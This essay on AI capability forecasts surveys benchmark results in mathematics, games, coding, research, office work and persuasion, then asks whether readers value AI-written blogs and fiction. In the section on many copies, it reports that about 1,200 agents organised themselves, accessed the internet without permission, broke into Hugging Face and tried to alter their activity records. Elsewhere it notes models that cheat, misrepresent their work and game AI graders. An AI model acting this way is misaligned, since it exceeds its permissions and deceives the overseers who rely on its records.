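Tasks where these tendencies conflict would be better evidence of which is strongest than programming, which is easy to check, easy to divide into short pieces and profitable. Business strategy, for example, is valuable but hard to check quickly. If AI became excellent at it before it could solve obscure but checkable puzzles, that would suggest profitability matters more than ease of checking.

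### From automated coder to superhuman researcher

The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research first and most other work afterwards. Its first milestone is the automated coder, a system that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build human-level AI. People would still choose the experiments. The company could write code quickly and cheaply but would have no more chips than before, so its progress would depend on how much it learned from each experiment.

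The group uses "research taste" to mean skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. In its model, taste improves as AI systems improve, and better taste speeds up the research that produces the next system. The second milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is AI that can do all the work of AI research better than people can, including choosing experiments. AI that matches top experts in virtually every cognitive task comes later still, and is the first stage that would require writing excellent novels and essays. In *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, only about half a year separates the superhuman coder from the superhuman AI researcher.

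Respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected AI to be able to download and fine-tune a language model by 2028, replicate a published study in 2035 and carry out an original one in 2042. They expected AI to be able to do the whole job of an AI researcher later than HLMI, so after 2047. Replicating a study is close to what an automated coder does, because there is a published result to aim for, while an original study, which respondents expected seven years later, needs some taste.

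Much of the disagreement is about whether AI research speeds itself up. AI Impacts asked respondents about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median probability of a dramatic acceleration was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years. People who expect so little acceleration soon after HLMI have little reason to expect the last steps of AI research to go quickly.

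The respondents may also find it hard to forecast their own job. They skipped the question about AI researchers most often, though about 90% of those who saw it answered. The forecast date for AI researchers moved about 25 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, the largest change for any of the four occupations. An estimate that changes that much in 14 months isn't strong evidence, and the change brought the survey closer to the AI Futures Project's order.

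That order seems more plausible than the speed. AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own work first, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up research there. But it does so mainly by assisting people who still set the direction. Research taste is a form of judgment, and the feedback needed to train it is slow when the experiment is a large training run. Small experiments are faster, but their lessons don't always apply to larger models. If taste turns out to be hard to train, several years could separate the automated coder from the superhuman researcher, as the survey suggests.

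By the survey's dates, a robot can fold laundry as well as a shop employee at least 12 years before AI can carry out an original machine-learning study. In *AI 2027*, robots take over physical work on a large scale only after AI has taken over AI research. Laundry folding may therefore be an early test of which order is right.

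## Which of the implied capabilities exist at the end of 2026?

Anthropic's forecast for powerful AI has the nearest date. If it is right, AI systems should already have nearly every capability in Amodei's definition.

Few tests compare AI with experts directly. Most count how many problems with known answers a model can solve, or rank one model against another. They also favour work that a computer can mark, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes this as a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks. So a near-perfect benchmark score is good evidence that AI can solve that kind of problem, but weak evidence that it can do the job the problems come from.

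### Mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished math problems whose answers a computer can check. Mathematicians wrote the hardest group, Tier 4, to resemble short research projects. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated.

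The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch revised FrontierMath in June 2026 to fix errors in 42% of its problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. A model can't get credit on a problem whose official answer is wrong, so the early scores were probably a little too low, but that can't account for a rise of more than 90 points. The problems come from many branches of mathematics, so probably no single mathematician could match Astra's score.

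Even so, the people who chose those problems already knew the answers. Unsolved problems are a better test, though a claim to have solved one needs careful checking. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, but the model hadn't proved the results itself.

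OpenAI made a much larger claim in October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) describes some of them, including a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't establish whether the theorem is new or whether any mathematician cares about it, so the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of the work's value.

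One result from November is stronger evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous of the Millennium problems. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. At 40 lines a page, the shorter version is still about 1,900 pages, too long for most mathematicians to read closely.

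They may not need to, because if Lean accepts a proof, the main remaining risk is that the formal statement at the top differs from the real hypothesis, and that statement is short enough for people to check. Mowshowitz is reporting news and has not checked the mathematics himself. But if his account is right, AI has contributed to a proof that generations of the best mathematicians failed to find.

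This result is nearly enough to show that AI can prove unsolved theorems, as Amodei's definition requires. Some doubt remains about whether the AI could have done it independently, because Alpoge also worked on the proof. The result also doesn't show that AI can choose good problems, since mathematicians already knew that the Riemann hypothesis was important.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test whether AI can learn something new without help. It consists of small games with no instructions, so players have to experiment to learn the rules and how to win. People can solve all of them. The best AI model scored about 0.5% at launch. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

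On the same day, ARC Prize also gave Astra a score of 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that has features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context window. The Next Web (2026) titled its report *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize considers 62.7% the like-for-like figure.

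The higher score seems more relevant to a forecast about tasks, where notes and other workarounds count, though the lower score is the right one for comparing models. So with the right software, Astra roughly matches people at these games.

The large gap between the scores also suggests that much of what Astra lacked was good record-keeping, which fits the weakness in long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in earlier models. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. The games have simple rules and a clear way to win, and Astra is compared with ordinary people. A system could master all the games and still be slow to learn how a particular office works.

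### Software

Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. In January 2025 the share was in the low single digits.

AI can write most of a project's code while people still run the project. Anthropic sorts its AI research and development into six levels of automation, and estimates that more than 90% of the work has reached at least the fourth. At that level, AI does large pieces under close human direction, and people make the decisions and put the pieces together. Claude "leads" only 26% of the work, so roughly two-thirds is still done under close human direction. People also seem to be what slows the work down, since Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for someone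 to respond.

A more direct measure from OpenAI is how often its agents succeed on their own at each type of work. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds two categories to the three that OpenAI highlights in its summary.

| Type of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
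| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference, which means running finished models for users | 25% |

Ease of checking does not decide what AI can do. Inference code is not near the top of this table, even though engineers can test whether it works and time how fast it runs, whereas someone has to judge the answer to a technical question. How much damage small mistakes do may be a better explanation. An agent that monitors a training run mostly has to read numbers and notice when something looks wrong. One bad setting can ruin a launch, and inference code has to work inside a large system that the agent may see only part of. The tasks in some categories may also be longer, or researchers may be giving agents harder problems there.

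Whatever the reason, a company couldn't hand its inference engineering to agents that finish a quarter of the tasks alone. Inference engineering is specialist programming, the kind of work where AI looks strongest on benchmarks, and this company built the agents.

Some failures have little to do with how hard the task is. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. They add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar reputation among its users. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may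 not be what the user wants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company has "more work ahead" on making its models nice to work with.

A human contractor with these habits would lose clients, however clever they were. The habits matter more on long projects, where a misunderstanding on the first day can waste the rest of the week. The longest unaided projects on record, such as the 500,000-line conversion that Genewein and colleagues describe, avoid much of this risk because their goals are unusually clear.

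### Original research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on the whole job of a researcher. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished studies written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had written the original studies judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a similar outcome.

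Because the studies were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the answers in their training data, and the judges knew the questions as well as anyone could. But people who have just finished a study have firm ideas about how to do it and may be hard to please, and the test covered only two questions. The result shows that in mid-2026 AI could do the programming for a research project but could not produce a study that specialists accepted. It is weaker evidence about December, because both AI companies have since released stronger models.

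But Chan and colleagues also list successes. An automated system thought of research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a top machine-learning conference. Workshops usually accept much weaker papers than the conferences they belong to, so this doesn't meet the standard AI Impacts asked about. AI systems have also found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research. In some situations, they have predicted more accurately than people which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking.

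The last of these matters most for forecasts because it concerns research taste, the skill that the AI Futures Project expects to separate an automated coder from a superhuman researcher. But predicting which of several ideas will work is easier than thinking of a good one. In a recent project at Anthropic, AI agents designed every experiment, and people did little except set the direction.

OpenAI's researchers described a similar division of labour to the company, saying that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people. Those who worked on safety, and on the training that follows a model's initial training on text, credited people with all the main ideas, though models helped carry them out. Some who worked on the initial training had developed parts of it with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. These are recollections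 by people with an interest in their own contribution, but they are consistent with the rest of the evidence. AI does most of the labour of research and has started to supply a few of the ideas.

### Office work

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well AI does tasks from many occupations. Professionals compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. GDPval gives the model a full brief and all the necessary files, which office workers seldom get.

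A month later, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay, many of them involving design, video or audio. The best AI agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. That agent is far older than the models in use now, so the figure doesn't show what AI can do today. But the two tests together show how much the choice of tasks matters, because the first suggested that AI was close to professional standard and the second that it could hardly do any paid work from start to finish.

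The latest scores come from OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and most of them compare models with other models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra improved on its predecessor by 6.2 percentage points on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at about 5% of the estimated cost. These two scores aren't fully comparable, because Astra's covers all 122 tasks, while the leaderboard excluded nine of Fable's that a fallback model had done. Those nine tasks are 7% of the total, so including them could noticeably change the 5.5-point gap.

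OpenAI also says that Astra passed more than twice as many legal assignments as Fable. Any submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented court case, scores zero on the test's main measure, which is close to how a law firm would treat it. But Astra could have passed twice as many assignments as Fable and still failed most of them.

Another of OpenAI's results, on AA-AnalystAgent, is better evidence of whether a company could rely on the model. The benchmark consists of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91%, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. If it always got some questions right and the others wrong, its accuracy on a single attempt would be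 62.5%. The actual figure must be between the two. Even at 91%, about one answer in eleven would be wrong, so somebody would need to check them all.

These results are consistent with a model that does a large share of desk tasks well when somebody else has defined them, and does so far more cheaply than last year's models. None of them shows that AI is better than the 90th-percentile professional, which is the bar in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

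### Persuasion

AI has already beaten experts at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study, by researchers at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, is a preprint and had not yet been peer reviewed.

This is unusually direct evidence, because the opponents were among the best at what they do and the donations cost the donors money. Persuasion may also have come early for the same reason as mathematics, which is that success is easy to measure. A fundraiser finds out within minutes whether an appeal has worked, while most other skills with words are much harder to measure. But getting people to donate isn't the same as writing something they would look for and read to the end, and a persuasive argument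 can be a bad one.

### Judging evaluations and arguments

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes judgment tasks that matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

Designing an evaluation is a good example of a judgment task. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring, foresee how a model might cheat and make sure the result is meaningful. METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so they are well placed to spot a design that looks thorough but wouldn't be worth running.

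Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while the models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both reports could be true, because if the bar is a competent piece of work, a design could pass it and still add nothing to the evaluations METR already has. The phrases about the bar are the better guide, because they are METR's own words and "useful" is a journalist's paraphrase.

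A model that only just passes isn't better than an expert. The change over a year matters too, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from two grades, "clearly below" and "borderline above". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

The models did worse than humans on the philosophical arguments. METR may have used the same material as in September, when it ran five tests on Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days before the model's release (METR, 2026). One of the tests was Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of arguments with ratings. If the human ratings are the standard, the test measures how well a model agrees with thoughtful people. That is probably the best available method, but a model that saw a flaw the raters had missed would lose marks for it.

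Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed these more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that models do worse on open-ended tasks. OpenAI's researchers also think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One was confident of having a better sense than AI of which ideas deserve attention, but not at all confident that this would last long.

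### Many copies at once

Under Amodei's definition, millions of copies of the AI run at the same time and cooperate when needed. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing its research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. At OpenAI, agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once.

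Large numbers of AI agents can evidently organise themselves around a shared goal, at least a technical one. In July 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests, and each agent was meant to work alone. Nobody had told them to cooperate, but according to Chan and colleagues they set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

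The number of copies probably isn't the main obstacle. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research at about today's running costs, one leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. But copies share the same weaknesses, so if none of them can tell which of two research directions is better, adding more won't help much.

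In the table, "present" means AI has matched or beaten the people it was compared with, or done something no person had managed. "Partial" means it needs help, succeeds too rarely or falls short of experts. The table leaves out essays and fiction, for which the best evidence is what readers choose.

| Capability | December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prove unsolved theorems | Present | A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though with a mathematician's involvement |
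| Learn the rules of an unfamiliar game | Present | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features, but 62.7% without them |
| Persuade people | Present | Beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in one study |
| Write difficult codebases from scratch | Partial | Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's new code, but people still direct most of the work |
| Work alone for days or weeks | Partial | Week-long tasks about half the time on METR's suite, but only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI |
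| Carry out original research to a professional standard | Partial | Agents did all the engineering in two studies, and specialists rejected both |
| Do professional desk work | Partial | Good at well-defined tasks, with too many errors to go unchecked |
| Judge which ideas and arguments are good | Partial | Borderline at designing evaluations, below people at scoring philosophical arguments |
| Work together in very large numbers | Partial | About 1,200 agents organised themselves, but Amodei's definition requires millions |
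| Do anything a remote worker can, better than the best people | Absent | One failure is enough, and OpenAI's agents complete a quarter of its inference coding tasks |

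## Why is writing that readers value used as a test?

In March 2025 nostalgebraist, who also signs as nost, asked on LessWrong, "When will LLMs become human-level bloggers?" Many people on the forum expected AI to outdo Nobel Prize winners within a few years. Yet its moderators usually removed posts that AI had written, on the grounds that they weren't good enough. He found this combination very strange, and his argument goes roughly like this:

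1. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, will be able to write extremely good novels.
2. A blog post worth reading is much easier to write than an extremely good novel.
3. So AI will be able to write such posts by the time powerful AI exists, and probably well before.
4. In March 2025, AI couldn't write them.
5. So anyone who expects powerful AI soon should be able to say what is missing and when it will arrive.

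The argument doesn't show that powerful AI is far away, because the missing skill could appear quickly. But people who expect powerful AI soon have to explain why the skill is still missing, and the test gives everyone a way to follow progress. Anyone who reads blogs can say whether a post was worth their time, while few people can judge a new proof or a large program. Developers also have no answer key to train on.

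### Is a blog post the easier task?

A LessWrong commenter argued that AI doesn't have to learn skills in the order people do, so it might do great science and still blog badly. nostalgebraist answered that he was describing what the forecasters predict. Amodei's powerful AI would be able to do anything a remote worker can, better than the best people. Remote workers write research reports and long explanations for their colleagues, and nostalgebraist had often written up his own research on a former employer's internal blog. It would be odd for an AI to do all of that and have a specific weakness at writing public posts.

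He gives three reasons, each weaker than it looks, why blogging should suit AI better than writing novels: posts are short, readers forgive mistakes in them, and models have trained on a vast number of them.

A short text can take a long time to produce. A 2,000-word essay may need a week of reading first, which makes it a week-long task by METR's measure. Even writing a good comment can require knowing the post, the other comments and several older discussions, though all of that would usually fit in a large context window.

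Blog readers forgive mistakes in a post that gives them an interesting idea they can check for themselves, partly because they know the writer's record. They tend to challenge a newcomer who makes an unlikely claim. AI can copy a reliable writer's style without being as reliable, so readers who judge by style can't safely be as forgiving of its mistakes.

The training data consists of finished posts, most of which few people wanted to read. It rarely includes what gave the writer the idea, such as an afternoon in an archive or an argument with a friend.

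People find a blog post easier to write than a novel, and nostalgebraist, who has written both, finds novels far harder. It is less certain which is easier for AI, because a novelist can make up the material. This weakens the "probably well before" in his argument, but powerful AI should be able to blog either way, since blogging is remote work.

### Could AI really not do it?

nostalgebraist based his claim that AI couldn't write good posts on what people were reading, and there were exceptions. One person on the thread had read an AI-written piece four or five times and thought it among the best things they read in 2024, although it used made-up facts as part of its style. Another often preferred a chatbot's answers to LessWrong's own summaries. From 2019 to 2023, nostalgebraist ran a blog written by AI, which he classes as art or comedy that depended on the model's oddness. He grants that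 people read a great deal of AI text, but says they mostly read it for a fact or judgment they have asked for, and very few expect to find good writing in it.

People also read only a small part of what other people write. If a reader picked the best ten of every thousand posts, an AI that wrote as well as the typical blogger would not make the list, even though it would be a human-level blogger. Another participant predicted human-level blogging within one or two years, by March 2027 at the latest, but added that the average human blog is terrible. nostalgebraist has a higher standard in mind. He means posts that he and readers with similar tastes would think are good.

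But an AI can write a thousand posts in an afternoon. If even one in a hundred had been excellent, somebody could have published only those and built a following. As far as he could tell, nobody had. Excellent posts were probably rarer than that, or picking them out took more work than writing a post.

### Something to say

The most popular reply was that a worthwhile post requires "original seeing" as well as writing, meaning that the blogger first has to find something out about the world. A post about a strange rock needs hardly any reasoning, but somebody has to find the rock. On this view, AI in 2025 could write well enough but had no observations of its own to write about. One reader asked Claude 3.7 to comment on the thread, and it wrote a reasonable paragraph that began by mentioning the bloggers it subscribed to, although it didn't subscribe to any.

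Someone objected that many good bloggers follow a formula, such as summarising the week's news, or reading a few things about a neglected subject and giving a sensible opinion. But this also involves finding things out, and the two sides turned out to disagree very little. The harder step may be noticing which findings would surprise a reader.

If this explanation is right, AI's posts should improve as it gets better at searching, running experiments and remembering the results, even if nobody trains it to write better prose. And a model that gets its material from a person should already write good posts. One LessWrong author tried this in 2025 by giving Claude Opus 4.1 a detailed outline, an old draft and an example of his style. After many rounds of changes and substantial editing of his own, he published the result and was shocked by how good Claude had been. Other readers were less impressed.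 One who usually liked his posts had voted this one down, and blamed the AI after learning how he wrote it. When asked what was wrong, the reader called the style too polished, like an essay written for a grade. So Claude wrote a mostly good post when it was given something to say, but the prose still put off at least one reader.

### Training for it

A second explanation is that AI companies haven't tried. At a developer event in January 2026, after users complained that GPT-5.2's writing was harder to read than GPT-4.5's, Altman said, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, Futurism reported. A model's prose can therefore get worse while its reasoning improves, which is evidence against the idea that more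 capable models automatically write better.

This explanation predicts little progress until a company makes a serious attempt, and then a jump. Eliot made a small attempt in 2026 by training an open model on about 270 million tokens (words or parts of words) of human writing. He then trained it to prefer people's continuations of a text over its own, which halved the statistical distance between its writing and people's. He finds it a far more interesting writer than Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and a program for detecting AI text classified his samples as entirely human. But he picked the samples himself, and he admits that the model can write nonsense and that the last stage of training mostly taught it surface patterns. His experiment suggests that the familiar AI style is fairly easy to remove, but it doesn't show that the model can produce ideas worth reading.

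Training also needs people to judge which writing is good. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* that raters with little training reward superficial tricks. He discusses stories by DeepSeek's R1 and an experimental OpenAI model, both probably trained on such ratings. The stories are full of echoes, whispers and phrases that join an abstract noun to a physical object. These sound literary at first, but a reader who has met them in ten stories is sick of them. The essayist Gwern, in *Generative AI mode collapse*, blames the same kind of training for making a model's outputs less varied, which hurts creative writing in particular. If Alexander and Gwern are right, training on more quick ratings would make the problem worse, and writing quality would jump only when companies use more demanding readers or find another method.

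*Matthew Khoriaty's Shortform* suggests rewarding a model for the upvotes its posts and comments get on LessWrong. A commenter replied that the forum might ban the model for its bad comments before it had learned to write good ones, and that people's votes also depend on what they already think of the writer. Upvotes do at least come from people who chose to read the post, unlike most paid ratings.

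A related suggestion is that companies train chatbots to please the person in the conversation, which is a different skill from interesting a stranger. People often find their own exchanges with a chatbot fascinating and somebody else's boring. If the suggestion is right, a model could get better at conversation without writing better essays.

### A bar that moves

Readers may also be turning to blogs for whatever a chatbot can't give them. If AI can explain a new law well, readers don't need a blogger to do it, and they will still read only the posts that AI can't write. *The median take is taken*, an essay on LessWrong, advises writers to offer insights that readers couldn't get by asking Claude. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, Alexander predicts that AI systems will review evidence as well as he does within a few years, and he expects his own reviews to lose their purpose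 as a result.

On this account, AI would always seem to lag behind bloggers, however good it became. One participant proposed comparing AI's posts with human posts from a fixed year such as 2020, much as the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with the professionals of 2025. If the moving bar is the whole explanation, AI should beat the older posts but keep losing to current ones.

Powerful AI must still meet the bar as it moves. If people can still write posts that a chatbot can't, they do some remote work better than AI, which Amodei's definition rules out. The fixed comparison is useful for measuring progress, but the comparison with current posts determines whether his forecast has come true.

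### Readers who want a person

People also read blogs for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the text: to find others who share their interests, to read what their friends are reading, or to know that a story really happened to the person telling it. Press Gazette's *Experts bullish on newsletters even if 'gold-rush' phase is over* quotes the newsletter writer Marc Rubinstein, who thinks a personal voice gives him some protection from AI. It also reports that the Guardian columnist Marina Hyde, who left the paper in October 2026 to write on the newsletter site Substack, had more than 49,000 subscribers by early December. Many presumably followed her because they already knew her work.

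Some writers protect this link. Willison (2026), who blogs about LLMs, uses them for proofreading and software documentation, but writes anything that contains an opinion or the word "I" himself. He objects to a model making up reasons for his decisions.

Some readers do not care who wrote a text. In Wisdom of Crowds' *Can AI Save Us From the Writers?*, the author says that the more he uses AI for research, the less he cares who wrote a piece. He is tired of essays about personalities and wants to argue about ideas. *LLMs and Literature* argues more generally that a text can have literary value without a human mind trying to communicate through it.

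If readers' preference for human authors is what holds AI back, AI posts should beat human ones when readers don't know who wrote them and lose when they do. Losing when labeled isn't always due to prejudice, though, because a reader who can't check a post may reasonably trust it less if nobody's reputation suffers when it is wrong.

### Memory across years

Some of the best blogs are valuable as a whole because their writers develop ideas over years and return to old posts to correct them. One participant guessed that an AI blogger posting every day could remember about a month of its own work with a context window of 200,000 tokens. That allows about 6,700 tokens a day, or roughly 5,000 words, for the post and all the notes behind it. At that rate, a window of a million tokens would hold five months of work.

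If this explanation is right, AI will write good single posts long before it runs a good blog. The explanation's weakness is that human bloggers don't remember everything either, and an AI could search its archive as they do. But finding an old post is much easier than realising that today's news contradicts it.

### Four tests

"Readers value it" could mean at least four things, and each asks more of AI than the one before.

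| Test | What readers do | Could a poor text pass? | Could a good text fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | They can't tell which text AI wrote | Yes, if the human texts are poor too | Yes, if its style is recognisable |
| Blind preference | They choose AI's text without knowing who wrote it | Yes, if they judge quickly and like cheap tricks | Yes, if the human text is even better |
| Labelled preference | They choose AI's text when they know | Yes, if they are curious about AI | Yes, if they want a person |
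| Unprompted reading | They come back for more without anyone asking them to | Probably not for long | Yes, if they have never heard of it |

LessWrong's staff once tried a version of the weakest test. They built a feature that generated comments and had moderators guess which comment a respected user had really written. One of the staff recalls that none of the AI's comments were great, though some were interesting, and the feature never launched. A commenter on the post *Don't let LLMs write for you* had AI models review recent studies of whether people can spot AI text. Most of the data came from 2023 and 2024 models, so people would probably be worse at spotting text from today's models. But a dull AI post can pass for a dull human one, so passing doesn't show that readers would value the post.

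The test of whether readers value a piece of writing should be whether they prefer it without knowing who wrote it. nostalgebraist's standard is "content that would be straightforwardly good if a human wrote it", and hiding the author is as close as an experiment can get to that. Tests that label the writing as AI, or that check whether people read it unprompted, also measure what readers think of AI, how well known the writer is and whether their friends read the same things. An AI whose writing was preferred except when labelled could still count as HLMI, because the definition exempts any advantage of being human. If people read an AI's writing unprompted, that is excellent evidence that they value it, but most human bloggers fail this test.

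A quick vote between two paragraphs isn't enough, because the AI poems that have beaten human poets in blind contests rely on easy tricks, as Alexander notes. A fair test would use several whole pieces by the same system, so that readers have time to tire of its habits. The readers should be people who already read that kind of writing, and the human texts should be ones they would have chosen anyway. The AI should find its own subject and write without a person's help. Anthropic once ran a blog on which Claude drafted the posts and human experts and editors reworked them, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s new AI-written blog is more of a technical treat*. The popularity of such a blog would be little evidence of what Claude can do alone.

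In 2025, nostalgebraist's evidence was mostly that people didn't seek out AI's posts. His conclusion that AI lacked the skill to write posts readers value also depends on readers not valuing them even when they don't know an AI wrote them. He had good reason to think this was true, because the moderators complained about the posts' quality and he found AI's fiction bad himself. But readers rarely get the chance to prefer an AI's post on a forum that removes them.

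## Do readers value what AI writes now?

In several experiments where readers didn't know who wrote each text, those without literary training usually liked AI's writing at least as much as the human writing it was compared with. But nearly all these experiments used fiction that takes a few minutes to read, and many of the models were more than a year old when the results appeared.

### Short stories

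Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published the most widely reported experiment, *Bot or not*, in 2026. They took three stories from established literary journals and generated three more with ChatGPT 4.0. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of the six, and the human and ChatGPT stories had comparable themes. Sears and Weisberg told about half the readers that a person had written their story and the rest that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true.

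Readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher for quality than human-written ones and found them more absorbing. They also gave higher ratings to stories they believed were written by humans. ChatGPT stories falsely labeled as human-written therefore got the highest ratings, as The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports. Both kinds of story carried the same mix of labels, so the comparison between them is effectively blind.

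With about 280 readers per story, Sears and Weisberg can be confident of how the public feels about these six stories, but much less confident about AI stories and journal stories in general. One unusually bleak human story could have moved the average. Editors of literary journals also don't choose stories for their appeal to the general public. According to The Indian Express, Sears and Weisberg suggest that ChatGPT's stories did well because they were more fluent, easier to follow and more cheerful. A regular reader of literary journals might dislike them for the same reasons.

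In two further experiments, 905 people read one story by ChatGPT and one by a person, and guessed which was the person's. In the first experiment 39.4% guessed correctly, and in the second, some months later, 52% did. Sears and Weisberg conclude that people can't tell the difference, but 39.4% is too low for random guessing. If roughly half of the 905 took part in that experiment, random guessing would give a result between 45% and 55% about 19 times in 20. These readers apparently noticed a real difference but misinterpreted it. They may have liked ChatGPT's story more and assumed that a person wrote the better story, since people who relied on their own enjoyment tended to guess wrong. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better than others, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction didn't.

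In December 2026, the American radio programme Marketplace described the study as new research in *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026). The paper is new, but "ChatGPT 4.0" presumably refers to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal test with a later model, ChatGPT 5. He and three other established authors each wrote a short story on the same subject, and ChatGPT wrote four. According to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, 964 people rated the stories and on average correctly identified the source of three of the eight, fewer than the four expected from guessing. An AI story got the highest rating, and the AI stories were rated higher on average than the human ones. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* names the other authors as Janny Wurts, Christian Cameron and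 Robin Hobb.

These readers were better qualified than a random sample of adults, because many were Lawrence's fans and knew the genre. The authors were probably not at their best. Hobb, for example, is famous for a series of novels written over decades, and a short piece on a set subject uses little of the skill her readers admire.

### Imitating famous authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used more demanding readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs). The writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 famous authors, including Ernest Hemingway and Han Kang. Writers and models received the same instructions: 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style and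 a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

Readers then saw pairs of passages, one by a human and one by AI, and chose the better-written one without knowing which was which. The readers were the 28 writers, who judged each other's work but never their own, and 516 college-educated people without special training.

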